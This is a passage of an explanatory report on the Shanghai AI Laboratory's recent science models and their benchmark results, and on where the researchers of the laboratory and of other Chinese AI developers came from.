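Since 2024 the laboratory has turned increasingly to models for scientific research. *Intern-S1-Pro*, from March 2026, has one trillion parameters and covers more than 100 specialised tasks in chemistry, materials, biology and earth science. It is a mixture of experts, a model with many sub-networks that uses only a few of them, about 22 billion parameters in total, for each token.

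The laboratory built the new model by copying and expanding the experts of a smaller one, Intern-S1. At this scale, frequently selected experts can overload the processors that hold them while other processors sit idle. The engineers therefore divided the experts into eight groups, one for each processor in a set, and made the model select the best expert in each group instead of the best eight overall. This gives each processor the same amount of work. The new model is four times the size of Intern-S1, but training efficiency fell by only about 20%.

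The laboratory launched the model's successor, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, on 17 July 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and published the technical report, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), in August. This time the laboratory aimed to build an agent, a model that can plan, use software tools and correct itself over many steps of a research task. The new model has 397 billion parameters, but it scored higher than its trillion-parameter predecessor on most of the tests that appear in both reports.

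| Benchmark | Intern-S1-Pro | Intern-S2-Preview-397B | Best other model in the August report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions (DNA, RNA and proteins) | 52.5 | 56.9 | 13.9, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Mol-Instructions (biological molecules) | 48.8 | 52.4 | 40.5, GPT-5.5 |
| SciReasoner (reasoning across sciences) | 55.5 | 64.0 | 61.2, GPT-5.5 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 63.3 | 68.8 | 71.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
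| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.6 | 89.8 | 91.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| ResearchClawBench (whole research projects) | Not tested | 18.4 | 23.4, GLM-5.2 |

Intern-S1-Pro trained on the dataset that accompanies Biology-Instructions, with the wording improved, while general models like Gemini probably did not prepare for its unusual formats. Intern-S1-Pro's huge lead in biology therefore does not show that it knows four times as much biology as Gemini, but it does show that a large general model can learn well from specialist data. Intern-S1-Pro also beat a specialist model trained on the same data, by 52.5 to 39.2 on average, though it did worse on a few of the 21 tasks. On ResearchClawBench, which requires a model to carry out a study from raw data to a written report, the Shanghai model was behind both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

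The SciReasoner figures are harder to trust. In March, GPT-5.2 scored 13.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 14.7. By August, their successors GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 61 and 60, and the Chinese rivals' scores had risen by similar amounts. It is more likely that the laboratory changed how it ran or scored the test than that every competitor improved so much in five months. If so, the fourfold lead that *Intern-S1-Pro* presents as a main result mostly reflected the test conditions.

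The August report also includes an experiment in adding knowledge without retraining the model. A separate network, the Memory Decoder, learns one subject and makes its own prediction of the next token. A small router then mixes the two predictions:

$$
p_{\text{final}}=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}
$$

If the main model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the memory gives it 0.8 and the router sets *λ* at 0.3, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. A biology memory with 4 billion parameters raised the Biology-Instructions score from 56.92 to 60.32. NetEase's article on the launch, *397B参数追平万亿模型，上海AI Lab发布科学智能体新基座* (2026), presents the Memory Decoder as part of the released model, but *Intern-S2-Preview* treats it as a separate extension. The article also describes Mobius, a design that separates stored knowledge from reasoning inside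 the model itself and has its own report, *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026).

The laboratory built an earlier 35-billion-parameter version, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rather than from scratch. The 397-billion-parameter model probably also started from Qwen3.5, since it is the same size as the largest Qwen3.5 model in the August comparison.

### Atria Dawn Preview

*Atria Dawn* (September 2026) goes further in this direction. Atria Dawn Preview is an agent for research and engineering, built on a 744-billion-parameter model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. The laboratory lists the paper with its own on Hugging Face, but Atria Dawn Preview doesn't carry the Intern name.

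Atria Dawn had the highest reported score on 5 of 16 benchmarks, including 86.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. But Claude Opus 5 has no score on 3 of those 5. Atria Dawn scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on 3 of the 12 benchmarks where both have scores.

The team also studied its own work, using 769 task records from 56 people. Participants judged that about a third of the tasks they completed with AI would have been infeasible without it. The agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. Because the developers rated their own work afterward, the results are better evidence of how the team worked than of how much time the agents saved.

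### SIAT and SenseTime in the 2026 reports

The title pages of *Intern-S1-Pro* and *Intern-S2-Preview* name only the Shanghai laboratory, not SIAT or SenseTime. Both contact addresses for *Atria Dawn* are at Fudan. One appears to belong to Gui Tao, who was also an author of InternLM2, so the Fudan connection has lasted. NetEase mentions one partner for Intern-S2-Preview, the computing platform around Huawei's Ascend chips.

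SIAT was already missing from InternLM2 in 2024. SenseTime's absence from the 2026 reports is new, but those reports also use a different format. They credit a team at the laboratory without giving each contributor's employer, so the team could include people with a second post at SenseTime or SIAT.

*Intern-S1-Pro* lists Qiao, Lin and Zhou Bowen among its contributors, but the list is alphabetical and doesn't indicate their roles. Qiao and Lin were therefore still involved in the laboratory's work in March 2026, two years after the biographies that give their titles. Qiao is the only one of UniFormer's seven authors on the list.

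## What these careers show about how China staffs its leading AI laboratories

Qiao Yu's career fits three accounts of how China staffs its AI laboratories. Public institutes may train people whom companies and state laboratories then hire. One professor's contacts, in this case Tang Xiao'ou's, may matter more than any institute. Or state laboratories and companies may recruit equally from each other. All three could be partly true, but the staffing of other Chinese developers helps show how much each explains.

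### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

The best data on training concern DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model challenged assumptions about the American lead in AI in January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, had records for 211 of them and affiliations for 201. Of the 201, 55% (111) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 24% (49) had been affiliated with an American one at some point.

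In a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution (2026), a policy institute at Stanford, the same researchers added the papers for DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models. The pool grew to 356 people, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had purely Chinese careers. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

Zegart and Johnston call CAS the "strategic center of gravity" of this network, but that depends on counting CAS together with 153 affiliated institutions. Counted this way, it is linked to 53 of the 211 authors, a quarter of the total. CAS itself accounts for only 18, fewer than Peking University's 20 and just ahead of Tsinghua's 16. Any one institute may have contributed very few of the 53, so the total is not evidence about SIAT in particular. An affiliation also doesn't necessarily mean training. Tang was affiliated with SIAT for years but was not trained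 there.

OpenAlex also seems to confuse people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston include Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Tech Buzz China (2026), in *Forget the Leaderboard*, traces him from Zhejiang University to the hedge fund High-Flyer and then to DeepSeek, with no time in the United States. Zegart and Johnston also found authors listed as currently affiliated with Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, unlikely employers for people who build language models. Merging two people's records adds institutions to a career and makes it look more international, so the true share of researchers with purely Chinese careers is probably above 55%. The same mistake could inflate the count for CAS.

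This may help explain a disagreement about the 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers. The Hoover Institution update counts only 10 of them as having purely Chinese careers, while Tech Buzz China describes the company's core researchers as entirely educated in China. Short posts abroad after a Chinese degree could also explain some of the difference.

Tech Buzz China estimates that about 605 AI researchers received doctorates in China in 2025, nearly eight times as many as in 2015, and that about 79% of China-trained PhDs stay in the country.

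There seems to be no similar study of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The closest source is *Conghui He*, a staff page from OpenDataLab, the laboratory's group for datasets and document-reading software. Four of the seven researchers on the page took doctorates at Tsinghua. A fifth, Wang Bin, took his at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose students work in institutes across the academy, but the page doesn't list his institute. None of the seven lists a post at SIAT. This is one group in a large laboratory, but it fits the DeepSeek data in that public institutions train most of these researchers and the big universities matter at least as much as CAS.

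### Founders and their former employers

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report on the ownership of Chinese AI companies, identifies five independent developers that are ahead of the rest. Their founders had quite different backgrounds.

| Developer | Founded | Founder | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Tang Jie and colleagues | Tsinghua's computer science department |
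| MiniMax | 2021 | Yan Junjie | CAS Institute of Automation, then SenseTime |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer, his own hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Tsinghua, then Carnegie Mellon |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin | Microsoft |

Zhipu is the closest parallel to SenseTime, since academics built both companies out of their own university groups. Tsinghua still owns 3.5% of Zhipu. Moonshot also has a Tsinghua founder, but he left for an American doctorate before starting the company. DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern, because Liang funded it through his hedge fund and didn't build it out of a professor's laboratory.

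A CAS institute played a clear part in only one of the five founders' careers. According to MiniMax's prospectus, Yan received his doctorate in AI from the CAS Institute of Automation in July 2015. He spent more than six years at SenseTime, where he became a vice-president and deputy head of research. Nobody has documented a SIAT graduate following the same route from a public institute through a company to a leading developer. Yan worked with SIAT, since he shared its 2019 video prize with Qiao, but he was already a SenseTime executive by then.

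SenseTime helped to produce MiniMax, one of the five leading independents, as well as part of the Shanghai laboratory. KrASIA's *After DJI, SenseTime alumni emerge as a new draw for investors* treats MiniMax as the main example of a group of start-ups founded by former SenseTime staff. Tech Buzz China similarly found that the founding teams of StepFun and Baichuan each came largely from one earlier employer.

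WireScreen found that 16 of the 52 leaders of Chinese AI listed by the news site *The Wire China* in February 2025 had worked at Microsoft. Most of them had been at Microsoft Research Asia, the laboratory the company opened in Beijing in 1998. The 16 include Xu Li, SenseTime's chief executive. Tang also led a group at Microsoft Research Asia, from 2005 to 2008, so what looks like his personal network overlaps with a larger one that he didn't create. Journalists chose the 52 for their prominence, so the careers of ordinary staff may look different.

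The Shanghai laboratory's history after Tang's death in December 2023 also gives some indication of how much depended on him. Its next director, Zhou Bowen, apparently came from outside Tang's network, and the laboratory later released much larger models. Tang's contacts probably explain who led the laboratory's early work better than how it has run since. But Lin Dahua and Qiao both stayed, so part of his network remained.

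Qiao also kept his tie to SIAT, at least formally. WireScreen's version of the 2025 list names him as both lead scientist in Shanghai and a professor at SIAT in Shenzhen, at least three years after the UniFormer paper first showed him in both places.

### People who worked with both SenseTime and the laboratory

Conghui He's career shows how hard it can be to tell SenseTime's staff from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's. He heads projects at OpenDataLab and lists InternLM among them. After finishing a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2018, he worked at Tencent's WeChat. His profile lists no job at SenseTime, but his awards include a SenseTime prize for outstanding teams in 2021 and the company's highest team award in 2023, when his team ranked first out of 100.

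He may have left a job at SenseTime off his profile, or SenseTime may have given prizes to teams that included laboratory staff. The first explanation is likelier, because his 2019 award from Tencent matches a job he does list. Either way, he worked closely with SenseTime after the laboratory opened. The profile doesn't say when he joined the laboratory, so the awards don't show that he held both posts at once.

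Dai Jifeng, now an associate professor at Tsinghua, lists former posts at Microsoft Research Asia, SenseTime's research arm and the Shanghai laboratory. Lin is the clearest case of overlap. WireScreen still listed him as SenseTime's chief scientist for AI infrastructure in February 2025, a year after he helped lead InternLM2 in Shanghai.

The laboratory also recruits from other companies. According to the OpenDataLab page, Wu Lijun came from ByteDance and had earlier worked at Microsoft Research Asia. Zhang Wentao, a Peking University professor who advises the laboratory, had been at Tencent and Apple. Zhou, the director, had also spent most of his career at companies. A state laboratory can evidently attract experienced people from industry, at least into senior posts.

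Moves from the laboratory to companies are much harder to find. Dai left for a university, and there is no well-documented group of researchers who left for companies. This is weak evidence that few have done so. Without an alumni list like the CUHK laboratory's, it is impossible to say whether the laboratory gains more people from companies than it loses to them.

Exchange between companies and public institutions is common across Chinese AI. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of papers at leading conferences, found that Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba co-wrote the most papers with academic institutions. Six of the ten most active companies were Chinese and four were American.

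### New graduates and doctoral students

The laboratory also hires people at the start of their careers. Shanghai AI Lab's *上海人工智能实验室 2026届全球校招开启*, a recruitment notice for 2026 graduates, advertised more than 100 posts and offered access to very large computing clusters. Some posts were in products, operations and customer solutions, as one would expect at a company. A CAS physics institute carried the notice on its education website, so the laboratory reaches students in the academy directly.

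It trains doctoral students too, through joint programmes in which a university enrols them and they do research at the laboratory. OpenDataLab lists 15 students who started or were due to start between 2024 and 2026:

| University | Joint students |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 8 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 3 |
| Peking University | 1 |
| CUHK | 1 |
| Zhejiang University | 1 |
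| East China Normal University | 1 |

More than half of the group's 15 students are at a university in the same city. Some come from CAS through the University of Science and Technology of China, which belongs to it, but none are at SIAT. One is at CUHK, where many of the people in this report started.

Joint training gives the laboratory several years to judge a student before deciding whether to offer them a job. It also means the laboratory both trains and employs researchers, which makes the distinction between public bodies that do one and those that do the other less clear. Shanghai has used the same approach on a larger scale at the separate Shanghai Innovation Institute. The institute had enrolled more than 800 doctoral students with 31 universities by July 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Innovation institute in Shanghai cultivates top-tier talents for artificial intelligence*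 (2026).

### How close the laboratory is to the frontier

MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes state-backed laboratories like Shanghai's as frontrunners in advanced AI, in contrast to the United States, where big companies lead. MERICS wrote this after November 2024, and company models have since taken most of the attention. Tech Buzz China's guide to the ten Chinese laboratories "that actually matter" lists only company laboratories and leaves out Shanghai's. The guide focuses mainly on business, which put a state laboratory at a disadvantage, but it also covers models and researchers, and its compilers evidently considered it complete without Shanghai.

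The laboratory looks stronger when judged by model size. When it released the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro on 4 February 2026, it described the model as the largest open-source science model in the world, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Intern-S1-Pro is no longer especially large among general models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to an article on Fudan University's website. Parameter count is also a poor guide to ability, since Intern-S1-Pro's successor is smaller but stronger.

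Outside evaluations show more clearly how capable the leading Chinese models are. DeepSeek's V4 entered the Code Arena coding ranking in fourteenth place in April 2026, behind models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. In September, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity. Anthropic judged it about as capable in that field as its own Claude Mythos Preview, released to partner organisations in April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so on that measure the best Chinese open-weight model was about four months behind a leading American one.

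Most of the evidence on the Intern models comes from the laboratory itself, so their exact rank is uncertain. In the laboratory's August tests, Intern-S2-Preview led on several science benchmarks, but it was behind GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model that CAISI tested, on whole research projects. The laboratory is therefore probably among the leaders in models for science and some way behind the best Chinese companies in general ability.

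The Shanghai AI Laboratory now draws on companies for trained models as well as for people. It did the expensive first stage of training InternLM2 itself, but it has recently used base models from Z.ai and Alibaba. This is sensible for a laboratory that wants to concentrate on science, though it means that some of its models' strength comes from the work of other developers' staff.

The state has other ways to support frontier models. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models but was not the only cause. Some of that support goes to companies. WireScreen traced 18.1% of the ownership of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, none of which is listed as a direct shareholder. Public money can therefore help pay for a leading model even when the people who build it don't work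 for a state laboratory.

### Safety research

Tang's old laboratory also supplied people who work on AI safety in Shanghai, including Lu Chaochao. Lu led the Shanghai laboratory's Safe AI work as of April 2025, according to SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a biography from a Singapore government conference on AI. He took a master's degree under Tang at the CUHK Multimedia Laboratory, where he worked closely with Wang Xiaogang, who later co-founded SenseTime. He then moved to Cambridge for a doctorate in machine learning, jointly supervised by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany.

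Lu's time in Hong Kong may help explain how he came to the Shanghai laboratory, but his doctoral training in Europe was longer and more recent. Li Weijia, an adviser to the laboratory who teaches at Tsinghua's Shenzhen graduate school, was a postdoctoral researcher at the CUHK laboratory. Her work includes methods and benchmarks for detecting AI-generated images. Neither biography mentions SIAT.

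Their work matters beyond the laboratory because China had no official counterpart to the AI safety institutes that nine countries and the EU brought together in November 2024. MERICS considered the Shanghai laboratory an important player whether China chose a single institution or a national network to coordinate its safety work.
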